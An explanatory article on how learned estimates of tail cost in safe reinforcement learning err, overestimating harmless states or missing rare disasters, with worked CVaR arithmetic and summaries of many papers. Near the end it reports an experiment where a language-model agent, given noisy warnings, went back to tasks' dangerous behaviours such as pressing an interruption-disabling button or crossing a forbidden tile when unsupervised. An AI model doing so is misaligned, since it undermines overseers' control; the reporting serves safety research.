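# Phantom and missed catastrophes in learned estimates of tail cost

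## Tail-cost estimates and the two ways they err

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's position and speed), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which training changes to increase the total reward. Designers who care about safety often add a second number, the cost, to measure harm. The cost is zero when nothing bad happens and higher for worse outcomes.

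Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the standard form of the problem in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit, called the cost constraint.

An agent cannot simply look up whether an action respects the constraint, because the harm may arrive many steps later. It relies on a cost critic, a learned function (usually a neural network) that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction of the cost to come. Training pulls each prediction towards the cost the agent has just met plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, so an error at one state can spread to the states that lead there. These errors matter in practice. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained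 Optimistic Exploration*, name biased estimates of cumulative cost as one of two reasons why a common family of safe-learning methods breaks its limits. (The other is exploration that ignores cost.)

### The average of the worst outcomes

A limit on expected cost is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows why with simple algebra. If a terrible outcome has a small probability ε and every other outcome costs almost nothing, the expected cost is about ε times the cost of the terrible outcome, which can be small enough to look harmless.

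Suppose that in a toy world, a policy leads the agent to one of 10,000 states, each equally likely. Ten of them are disasters with a cost of 100 each, and the other 9,990 cost nothing. The base rate, meaning the true share of catastrophic states, is 0.1%, and the mean cost is 10 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.1. The policy would satisfy a constraint that allows a mean cost of up to 1, even if there were ten times as many disasters.

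The usual remedy is tail weighting, which means judging a policy by its worst outcomes instead of its average. The most common measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which part of the literature calls expected shortfall. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) describes it as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", where α is the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail. At α = 1%, the tail of the toy world holds 100 states, ten disasters and ninety harmless ones, so the CVaR is 1,000 / 100 = 10, a hundred times the mean. CVaR rises as α shrinks, from 1 at α = 10% to 100 at α = 0.1%, then stays at 100 for any smaller α because the toy world contains nothing worse.

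The same number follows from the description in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), which treats CVaR as an expected cost under distorted probabilities. The distortion makes the expected cost as high as possible without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 1%, the limit is a factor of 100, so the probability of a disaster rises from 0.1% to 10%. At a cost of 100 per disaster, this gives 10.

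Sorting all outcomes and averaging the worst is easy with a list of 10,000 known costs. It is awkward during training, when the distribution of costs moves with every change to the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a form that needs no sorting. They worked on financial portfolios, but the mathematics carries over unchanged. With C for the cost and t for a trial threshold:

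CVaR at level α = the minimum, over all t, of t + E[(C − t)⁺] / α

Here (C − t)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or zero if it does not, and E is the average over all outcomes. Raising t by a tiny step increases the first term by that step and decreases the second by the step times the probability that the cost exceeds t, divided by α. These changes balance when exactly a fraction α of outcomes lies above t, so the best t is the border of the tail, known in finance as value-at-risk. Adding the tail's average excess over this border gives the average cost in the tail.

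In the toy world with α = 1%, t = 0 gives 0 + 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Raising t to 50 gives 50 + 0.05 / 0.01 = 55, and lowering it to −1 gives 109. The minimum is 10, as it should be.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that an average over random samples can replace the true average, and that the expression is convex in t, so its minimum is easy to compute. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) brought the formula into reinforcement learning. Its algorithms adjust t together with the policy to minimise one expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost below a tolerance.

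The 1999 derivation assumes a cost distribution without jumps, but the toy world's distribution consists entirely of jumps. Since 99.9% of its states cost exactly zero, the cost at the border of the worst hundredth is also zero. Averaging all costs at or above that border includes every state and gives 0.1, while averaging only the costs strictly above it gives 100. Acerbi and Tasche's definition includes just enough of the outcomes at the border to fill the fraction α (90 harmless states, not all 9,990) and gives 10. They also prove that it agrees with the minimisation formula in every case. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, the sequel to the 1999 paper, extends the theory to distributions with jumps, citing the many practical models that rely on scenarios and finite samples. Disaster data often resemble the toy world, with a few very large costs and many zeros.

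### Phantom and missed catastrophes

A real agent has only the critic's estimates, not the toy world's list of true costs, and those estimates can be too high or too low. A phantom catastrophe is an estimate well above the true cost of a state or action, as when the critic assigns 100 to one of the 9,990 harmless states. A missed catastrophe is an estimate well below the true cost of a disastrous state or action, as when the critic assigns 0 to one of the ten disasters.

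A phantom catastrophe makes the agent avoid something harmless and give up any reward there or beyond it. A missed catastrophe carries no penalty in the estimate, so even a modest reward can lead the agent into it.

Both errors are faults in the estimate, whereas a false alarm is a single occasion on which caution turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose one run in a hundred from some state ends in a disaster of cost 100. The correct expected cost is 1, and the correct CVaR at 1% is 100. An agent that avoids the disaster because of these figures will have been careful unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, even though both estimates are correct. Telling a phantom from a false alarm takes many runs from the same state, or independent knowledge of the odds.

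### Signs and labels

High cost is bad, so an estimate of tail cost that is too high is a phantom catastrophe and one that is too low is a missed one. Much of the literature uses the opposite convention, in which low values are bad. Acerbi and Tasche write about profit, and *Burning RED* (2024) defines CVaR on the left tail of reward. A critic that underestimates a state's value in reward terms overestimates its cost. "Underestimation" in a paper about reward therefore means undue pessimism, whereas in the work of Gao and colleagues, who measure cost, it means that danger looks smaller than it is.

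In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. In the same algorithm, they train two hazard critics, which predict the worst future breach of the safety constraint, and use the higher prediction. Both choices lean towards caution, although one takes the minimum and the other takes the maximum.

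Papers also use the letter α inconsistently, so a CVaR "at 99%" in one is usually the same quantity as a CVaR "at 1%" in another. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for a confidence level such as 0.99 and keep α for the threshold. Chow and colleagues divide by 1 − α, which makes α a confidence level, but then describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switches between using α as a confidence level and as a tail fraction within a few lines.

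The term "false positive" causes the most confusion, because authors define "positive" differently. Keswani and colleagues treat a verdict of safety as the positive, so their false positive is an unsafe step that the critic rates as safe, which is a miss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the same convention. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), the positive is a warning, so a false positive is an unnecessary warning.

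*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses both conventions for "false positive" and "false negative". It calls an unsafe state classed as safe a false negative, and describes this error as dangerous. A few sentences later it reports that simulations found no false positives, and takes this as confirmation that its estimated safe region lies inside the real one. That inference only works if "false positive" now means an unsafe state classed as safe. Error rates from different papers are not comparable until the reader has checked how each paper defines the terms.

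### Frequency, size and harm

One error can dominate the other by happening more often, being larger when it happens, or doing more damage, and the same error may not dominate in all three ways.

Published error rates can mislead because misses and false alarms are shares of different totals. Keswani and colleagues looked back over completed episodes and called a step unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later. On DroneRun, a simulated drone task, their hazard critic passed 25.7% of the unsafe steps as safe and flagged 32.4% of the safe steps as unsafe. They also report that 94.4% of the steps the critic passed were safe, and the three figures together imply that only about 13.5% of all steps were unsafe. The critic therefore wrongly flagged about eight safe steps for every unsafe one it passed. On two other tasks no violation occurred, so the miss rate is undefined, but the critic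 still flagged 9.2% and 20.3% of the steps.

These counts need some care because a violation after a step that the critic passed may result from the policy's later actions, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, and a single safe run cannot distinguish a phantom from a false alarm. The counts also cover only the actions the agent carried out. At each step the method draws 16 candidate actions and discards those with a bad hazard rating whenever a better-rated one is available, so the table omits any phantom that caused a good candidate to be discarded.

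Measuring the size of an error requires the true cost as well as the estimate. Gao and colleagues approximate the true cost by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, then subtract it from the critic's prediction. In the two algorithms they examined, the difference was persistently negative, meaning the critic underestimated the cost, as it does in a miss. In the toy world, a miss can be off by at most 100 if the critic never predicts a negative cost, while the error in a phantom has no limit unless the designer imposes one.

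Differences in frequency and size can also offset each other exactly, leaving the estimated mean and CVaR correct. Suppose the critic assigns 0 to one of the ten disasters and 20 to each of five harmless states, and gets everything else right. The five phantoms add 100 in total, which is as much as the single miss removes, so the estimated mean is still exactly 0.1. The worst hundredth now contains nine states at 100, five at 20 and eighty-six at 0, so the estimated CVaR is still exactly 10. Anyone who checked only those two figures would find no error, although the critic is wrong about six states, including one disaster.

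The harm from each error depends on what the agent does with the estimates. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* gives false warnings lower priority because a needless warning may be merely inconvenient, while a missing one can be catastrophic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* accepts flagging more safe episodes as unsafe for much the same reason. This seems right as a default for high-stakes systems, but it is a judgement about particular consequences, and neither error is inherently worse. For example, a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway because of a phantom catastrophe endangers the driver behind. How much caution is justified depends on the ratio of the two harms, which varies between applications.

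The harm from either error also depends on where it occurs. Gao and colleagues observe that an inflated cost can be useful in a dangerous region because it keeps the agent out, whereas an estimate that is too low encourages the agent to explore there. A phantom on the only route to the goal can make the agent fail the whole task, but it does no harm in a region the agent has no reason to visit. A miss also does no harm until the policy goes there. An error count over a fixed dataset can therefore rank the two errors differently from a count over the states the agent visits.

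## Small samples: usually too low, occasionally far too high

When disasters are rare, an estimate of their cost from a small sample tends to be either zero or several times the true value, even if the sample is fair.

### One fair procedure, two errors

Suppose an agent runs the toy world's policy 200 times and records each cost. Each run independently has a 0.1% chance of ending in a disaster that costs 100. The obvious estimate of the disaster frequency is the number of disasters divided by 200. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all the datasets the agent might have collected is exactly 0.1%.

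If each run has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance that all 200 runs avoid one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, and the estimated frequency is then zero. The other 18% of datasets contain at least one disaster, so their estimates are at least 0.5%, five times the true frequency. No dataset of this size can give the right answer, because 0.1% of 200 runs is 0.2, and the number of disasters must be whole.

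The same thing happens to tail cost. At α = 1%, the tail holds two of the 200 samples, so the estimated CVaR is the average of the two highest costs.

| Disasters in 200 runs | Share of datasets | Estimated frequency | Estimated CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1% | 100 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 1.5% or more | 100 |
| Average over all datasets | | 0.1% | 9.94 |
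| True value | | 0.1% | 10 |

The average error is zero for the frequency and nearly zero for the CVaR, but the typical error is large. The median estimate is 0 in both columns, so most datasets of this size contain no sign of the danger. Rare, large overestimates bring the average back up, but an agent works from only one dataset, so the errors don't average out for it.

Shorter records make the errors more lopsided. With 20 runs, 98% of datasets contain no disaster, and a single disaster makes the estimated frequency fifty times too high. Longer records help slowly. With 1,000 runs, 37% of datasets still contain no disaster, and another 37% contain exactly one, which gives the correct frequency and CVaR. The remaining 26% give at least double the true figures.

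Overestimates from small samples exaggerate a real danger. If the policy never led to disaster, every run would have a cost of 0 and every estimate would be correct. As long as the recorded costs are accurate, sampling alone cannot push an action's estimated tail cost above the cost of its worst possible outcome. If an estimate predicts a catastrophe that the action cannot produce, the error has another cause, such as a corrupted record or a model that generalises badly.

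### Why plug-in CVaR is too low on average

The average CVaR in the table is 9.94, below the true 10. The gap is small in this example, but the downward bias is systematic.

The estimate in the table is a plug-in estimate, which applies the definition of CVaR to the sample as if the sample were the whole population. In the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, this means replacing the true average excess with the average over the samples:

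F̂(t) = t + (sample average of (C − t)⁺) / α

For any threshold t fixed in advance, F̂(t) is unbiased, because a sample average is unbiased. Its expected value is F(t), the same expression with the true average. Let t* be the threshold that minimises F(t), so that F(t*) is the true CVaR. The plug-in estimate is the minimum of F̂(t) over all t, which cannot be higher than the value at t*. Therefore:

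E[minimum over t of F̂(t)] ≤ E[F̂(t*)] = F(t*) = true CVaR

The bias arises because the threshold is chosen separately for each dataset to make that dataset's estimate as low as possible. The argument holds for any cost distribution with a finite mean, even if the samples are not independent, as long as each follows the true distribution.

In the toy world, the missing 0.06 comes from choosing the threshold t afresh for each dataset. With t fixed at its best value, t* = 0, each disaster in the sample adds 50 to the estimate, so the possible estimates are 0, 50, 100, 150 and so on, and the average across datasets is exactly 10. Choosing t afresh changes the estimate only for datasets with three or more disasters, about one in 900. For those, t = 100 gives an estimate of 100, where the fixed threshold would have given 150 or more.

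The bias becomes severe when the tail covers less than one observation. At α = 0.1%, the true CVaR of the toy world is 100, but the tail covers only a fifth of an observation in 200 runs, so the plug-in estimate is the highest cost in the sample. That cost is 100 in 18% of datasets and 0 in the rest, so the estimate averages about 18.

*Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) derives an exact formula for the bias of a closely related estimate, the average of all samples above a fixed threshold. The bias is minus the true value times the probability that no sample crosses the threshold. With the toy world's numbers and any threshold between 0 and 100, that is −100 × 0.82 = −82, the same shortfall as before, and all of it comes from datasets with no sample above the threshold.

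The same problem affects training. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) presents a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates from a batch of samples how the CVaR would change with each of the policy's parameters. This estimate is biased because it depends on the sampled border of the tail, which is itself biased. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the right answer as the batch grows. In the toy world, though, 82% of batches of 200 runs contain no disaster. Every cost in such a batch equals the cost at the border, so the formula gives zero and the policy is not adjusted to avoid disasters.

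### Reserves that fail too often

Banks have long experience with this problem, because they must use a limited record of past losses to decide how much money to set aside for future ones. They can check their estimates with a backtest, which counts how often later losses exceed the estimate.

*Unbiased Estimation of Risk* (Pitera and Schmidt, 2016) argues that the usual plug-in methods systematically underestimate risk. It calls an estimate unbiased, in a different sense from the usual statistical one, if setting aside the estimated amount makes the future position acceptable. For value-at-risk, the loss level where the tail begins, this means that later losses should exceed the estimate exactly as often as intended.

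Pitera and Schmidt's first test used about 4,000 daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 share index from 1999 to 2014, divided into blocks of 50 days. They estimated the border of the worst 5% from each block and counted how many losses in the next block went beyond it. Losses went beyond the estimate read directly from the sorted sample on 6.9% of days, and beyond the one based on a fitted normal distribution on 6.1%. Real returns have heavy tails and change over time, which could explain why both rates were above the intended 5%, so they repeated the test on simulated, independent, normally distributed data. Over 10,000 repetitions, the rates averaged 6.7% and 5.7%, still above 5%.

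Part of the reason is that an estimate that is too low adds more failures than an estimate that is too high by the same amount prevents. Losses become rarer towards the extreme, so more of them fall just below the true border than just above it. Even an estimate whose errors average to zero can therefore fail too often.

In *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, Pitera and Schmidt (2020) simulated losses with a tail so heavy that the mean loss is infinite, and estimated the threshold for the worst 10% of losses from 42 observations at a time. The estimates read from the sorted sample averaged 10.57, above the true value of 9.82, yet later losses exceeded them 11.9% of the time instead of 10%. A few very large estimates had raised the average, while the typical estimate was too low.

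CVaR is not finite with a tail that heavy, so they used two milder settings for it. In the first, they estimated the average of the worst 5% from 50 tail losses at a time, by averaging only the worst two or three. These estimates averaged 6.14 against a true value of 6.70, about 8% too low. In the second, with parameters fitted to the S&P 500 index, the same method gave 6.80 against a true value of 7.07, about 4% too low.

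These average errors are small compared with the spread of the estimates, which had a standard deviation of 1.83 in the first setting and 2.40 in the second, roughly a third of the true value. The effect on the backtest was much larger than one would expect from the average error. In the first setting, a reserve meant to cover the average of the worst 5% of losses in effect covered only the average of the worst 10%.

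A second method fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the data and calculated the CVaR from it. In the first setting its estimates averaged 6.73, almost exactly right, but they still covered only the average of the worst 7.8%. Pitera and Schmidt's correction brought this figure down to 5.7%, close to the target, but the corrected estimates averaged 7.66, about 14% above the truth. With so few observations, getting the estimate right on average and making the reserve hold as often as intended require different estimates.

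Overlapping samples make the underestimation worse. Banks often measure losses over ten days by sliding a ten-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring samples share nine days. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, tested six common estimators on 250 samples with α = 2.5%. Overlap pushed the estimates systematically downward, and heavy tails amplified the effect. On market data covering twelve risk factors and 99 share portfolios, overlap roughly doubled the median tail fraction at which the reserve covered later losses.

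An agent's cost data often overlap similarly, since the total future cost from one step of an episode includes nearly all the future cost from the next. A similar downward shift seems likely, although Aichele and colleagues studied only financial losses.

With more data, estimates can still vary widely even when their average bias is small. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, drew samples of 5,000 to 50,000 from several heavy-tailed distributions and estimated the average of the worst 0.2%, so the tail held between 10 and 100 observations. The plain sample average often had low bias, and its main weakness was variance, especially for the heaviest tails.

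All of these tests use losses that vary smoothly, so a moderately bad day gives some information about a terrible one. In the toy world, a sample without a disaster gives no information about the tail. If an agent's disasters are like those in the toy world, the typical underestimate will be far larger than the few percent that Pitera and Schmidt measured.

### The same bias in entropic risk

CVaR is not the only measure with this problem. Entropic risk gives extra weight to high costs by averaging an exponential of the cost and then undoing the exponential with a logarithm:

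entropic risk = (1/a) × log E[exp(a × C)]

The number a sets the degree of risk aversion, with higher values putting more weight on the worst outcomes. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, show that the plug-in estimate is too low on average unless the cost is constant. This is because the sample average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm curves downward, so the average of the logarithm is below the logarithm of the average.

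In one simulation, an insurer sets a premium from 50, 100, 200 or 500 past losses, drawn from a gamma distribution, which has a fairly light tail. Even with 500 losses, insurers with high risk aversion underestimated the risk significantly, because the exponential makes the estimate depend heavily on extreme cases that the sample may not contain.

In the toy world, estimates of entropic risk have a much larger average bias than estimates of CVaR. With a = 0.1, the true entropic risk is 31.4. A sample of 200 runs gives an estimate of 0 if it contains no disasters, 47.1 if it contains one and 54.0 if it contains two. The average over all datasets is only 8.7. The chance of missing the disasters is still 82%, but the logarithm compresses the overestimates, so they no longer offset the zeros. One observed disaster makes the estimate 1.5 times the true value, compared with five times for CVaR.

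### What a record without disasters supports

In all these examples, the most common dataset contains no catastrophes, so the observed frequency is zero, however short the record. Zero is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats a warning from reliability engineering that assigning zero probability to failures not yet seen is inadequate for risk-averse decisions.

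An upper bound is more useful. If the true frequency is U, the chance of n independent runs without a disaster is (1 − U)ⁿ. The highest frequency at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time solves:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

For small U, the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so when no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound U on their frequency is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

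After 200 clean runs, the bound on disaster frequency is 1.5%, fifteen times the toy world's true frequency. At 1.5%, disasters would fill the entire worst hundredth of outcomes, so the clean record is compatible with any CVaR at 1% between 0 and 100. The bound on CVaR starts to fall below 100 only after about 300 clean runs.

It takes 2,995 clean runs to bring the bound on the frequency below 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this figure for deciding when software may process documents without human review. Even then, the bound on CVaR at 1% is about 10. That bound also assumes that the highest possible cost is 100, because the rule of three limits only how often an unseen disaster can happen, not how bad it would be.

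*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. If a model produces a harmful output on 0.1% of prompts, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. At 2,100 prompts the chance is 12%, and at 5,000 it is 0.7%.

Kaur also calculates how much a test result should change an evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator initially considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, a clean test with 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%, while a single harmful output raises it to about 61%. Clean results are stronger evidence against higher harm rates. At a rate of 1%, 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing the model below 5%.

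These calculations assume independent trials. When trials come in groups with similar results, clean records become more likely at the same true frequency, and the rule of three gives a bound that is too low. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the actual number of trials. For an agent, a thousand steps from ten episodes may therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand separate episodes.

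A record may also show no disasters because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers in a trial looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. An agent's record needs the same scrutiny if episodes end before delayed damage appears.

Using the upper bound as an estimate can also cause an error. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after the trials, and warns that the result can exceed the true frequency. In the toy world, an agent that replaced its estimate of zero with 3/200 would go from a missed catastrophe to a phantom one, because its estimate of the disaster's frequency would be fifteen times too high.

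## What a learned cost model predicts where disasters are rare

A sample average covers only the runs in the sample, whereas a cost critic estimates a cost for every state, including states unlike anything in its training data. The way it extrapolates to those states can make its estimates too high or too low.

### Reversion to the average cost

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, a neural network's predictions often drifted towards a single value. This value was close to the best guess the model could make without seeing the input. Researchers have often assumed instead that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

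That best guess depends on how training scores errors. With squared error, a common choice for cost critics, it is the average label, which is 0.1 in the toy world. If the critic falls back on 0.1 for an unfamiliar state, the error is too small to matter when the state is harmless, but the estimate is 99.9 too low when the state is a disaster. A classifier that predicts the probability of danger would fall back on the base rate, 0.1%, with the same effect. Unfamiliar states may well be catastrophic more often than familiar ones, because people who collect data tend to avoid danger. If so, the fallback is too low even on average.

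Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate model to tell the training inputs from the new ones. The more easily that model separated them, the closer the predictions generally came to the best constant. This pattern appeared under three ways of scoring errors and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

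The explanation lies in the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the weights responded mainly to a few directions in which the training inputs varied. Unfamiliar inputs lay further outside those directions, so their signal shrank in the later layers and the biases determined more of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant.

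Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers a simplified network, whose final bias depends only on the training examples it classifies by the narrowest margin. The bias approximates the best constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, but that condition could fail when disasters are rare. Even with one disaster per thousand states, those examples could include about as many disasters as harmless states, which would put the fallback nearer to "uncertain" than to "safe". None of the eight datasets concerned rare disasters, so a fallback near zero is an inference from the general pattern.

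They also report two cases where the pattern failed. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits specifically to fool a classifier, and its predictions moved away from the constant. In the other, a model that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages as they added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, if rubble appeared with high costs in the training images, a cost model might mistake specks of dirt on the camera for rubble and predict a phantom catastrophe.

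A broader exception is critics with only a few inputs, such as a robot's position and speed. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that only networks with many inputs, bounded outputs or layers that keep the signal within limits revert to a constant. Other networks usually continue the trend they had at the edge of their data. The paper illustrates this with networks trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. A network of ReLU units, which are built from straight lines, continues with a slope of about 6, so it predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

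Whether a cost critic overestimates or underestimates cost beyond its data depends on the trend at the edge of that data. If the predicted cost is rising there, it keeps rising, which creates a phantom catastrophe wherever the true cost levels off. If the true cost accelerates, as x² does, the prediction is too low. A falling trend can continue below zero. When disasters are rare, though, the predicted cost is flat at zero along most of the edge, so it stays at zero farther out and the critic misses any disaster there.

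Rocha and colleagues consider reversion to a constant the more dangerous failure in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible prediction than an obviously extreme one.

Theory gives less guidance about inputs that are only moderately unfamiliar. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data, relying on those models being less certain about shifted data than about familiar data. Their proof that the monitor works covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. Direct measurements still supported the mechanism on nine. Many of the new states an agent meets probably fall in this middle range, where neither an accurate prediction nor a fallback to the constant is guaranteed.

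Designers can also change the constant that a model reverts to on unfamiliar inputs. In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, an agent sorted images into ten classes, earning 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best blind choice. A model trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. Similarly, training the toy world's critic on equal numbers of disasters and harmless states makes the average cost label 50. The critic then reverts to that average in unfamiliar harmless states and predicts phantom catastrophes.

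### Blurred hazards

A critic can also misjudge a hazard that appears in its training data. Rocha and colleagues fitted y = x² with small ReLU networks that could bend in at most twelve places. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved the placement of the bends. To fit a small hazard on flat ground, a network needs several bends close together, and a few samples near the hazard may not be enough to place them correctly. The fitted cost then tends to be a low, wide hill where the true cost is a narrow spike.

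Suppose the toy world's 10,000 states lie in a line, with the ten disasters side by side somewhere in the middle, and the critic blurs the costs by predicting, for each state, the average over that state and its ten neighbours on each side. Each disaster then has a predicted cost of 1,000 / 21, or about 48, which is less than half its true cost. The 20 harmless states closest to the disasters have predicted costs between about 5 and 48. Blurring moves cost from the disasters to the states around them without changing the total, so the estimated mean is still exactly 0.1, and the CVaR at 1% is still exactly 10.

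The agent's choices depend on the predicted cost above which it refuses a state. If that threshold is 50, it accepts all ten disasters. If the threshold is 20, it avoids all ten but also refuses twelve harmless states.

The model underestimates the cost of isolated disasters more. If the ten disasters are far apart, it predicts a cost of only about 4.8 for each of them and for each of 200 harmless states around them. The agent with a limit of 20 now accepts every disaster. Lowering the limit enough to exclude them would also exclude all 200 harmless states.

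The neighbours may be far apart in physical space. Many recent systems use a world model, a learned simulator that compresses each camera image into a short code called a latent. A safety filter then blocks proposed actions that it rates as unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent, in which case the filter must treat them alike.

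When compression makes a safe state look like an unsafe one, a filter calibrated to accept very few failures rejects both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filter designs. The one with a separate encoder for safety had the least overlap between safe and unsafe states, rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. At least some of the other designs' rejections were therefore due to compression rather than real danger.

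### False danger labels

So far the recorded costs have been correct. Now suppose someone labels each of the toy world's 10,000 states as safe or dangerous, recognising all ten disasters but wrongly marking 0.5% of the 9,990 harmless states as dangerous. The data then contain about 50 false hazards and ten real ones, so about five out of six danger labels are wrong, although the labeller is right about 99.5% of the states. False labels outnumber real hazards whenever the rate of false labels exceeds the base rate of disasters, which is 0.1% here.

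If the labeller also overlooked disasters at the same 0.5% rate, the expected number of missed disasters would be 0.05, about a thousandth of the number of spurious hazards.

The effect of false labels on the critic depends on how closely it fits them. A critic that memorises the labels predicts a cost of 100 at 50 harmless states. A critic that averages over many similar states spreads random errors out and predicts a cost of about 0.5 at each harmless state. Averaging removes the phantom peaks, but it also flattens real hazards that are small. False labels also raise the average cost from 0.1 to 0.6, which raises the value that predictions revert to. Averaging doesn't help with systematic errors. If the labeller always mistakes steam for smoke, the critic predicts a phantom catastrophe in every steamy state.

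Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how well agents cope with false warnings. The agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned moves in small grid puzzles. It worked in three rounds of three attempts, and after each round it reviewed its rewards and warnings and rewrote its own rules. Dangerous steps always triggered a warning. Harmless steps triggered a false one with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The agent's instructions included a note that warnings might be noisy but didn't give the rate.

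The scores below include safety penalties that the agent could not see. The "no warnings" column comes from agents that rewrote their rules using rewards alone.

| Task | Danger | Score with accurate warnings | Score with no warnings | Effect of false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that disables interruption | 42 | 38 | None at any rate |
| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | 44 | 44 | None at any rate |
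| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 35 | Falls to 35 at 10% and above |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile when unsupervised | 41 | 17 | Falls to 17 at 20% and above |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | Falls to −10 at 5%, then recovers |

Gallego reports that with 50% false warnings, the average score was only 15% lower than with accurate ones. This average makes the agents look more robust than they were, because in each of the three tasks where false warnings did damage, the score fell to the level of agents that had received no warnings. The agents went back to the dangerous behaviour rather than becoming too cautious, so false danger signals led to missed hazards.

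Whisky & Gold is weak evidence of robustness because the reward alone was enough to teach the agent to avoid the whisky. Off Switch is better evidence because accurate warnings improved the score and false ones did no harm. Gallego's explanation is that pressing the button is so unlike ordinary movement that the agent can easily discount warnings about other steps.

For Boat Race, Gallego suggests that a few false warnings confused the agent, while a larger number prompted it to look for patterns. Chance could also explain the result, because the experiment was small. In separate runs of Absent Supervisor with accurate warnings, final scores ranged from 17 to 41 across three random seeds.

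Some of the agents' rules treated an action as dangerous only if it had triggered warnings at the same position in at least two attempts. Such a rule works well only when false warnings are infrequent. If a harmless action is repeated in all three attempts, the chance that it triggers two or more false warnings is 2.8% at a false-warning rate of 10%, but 50% at a rate of 50%.

Gallego expects missed warnings to be worse than false ones because they leave blind spots that the agent cannot filter out, but did not test this.

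### Hazards that training never included

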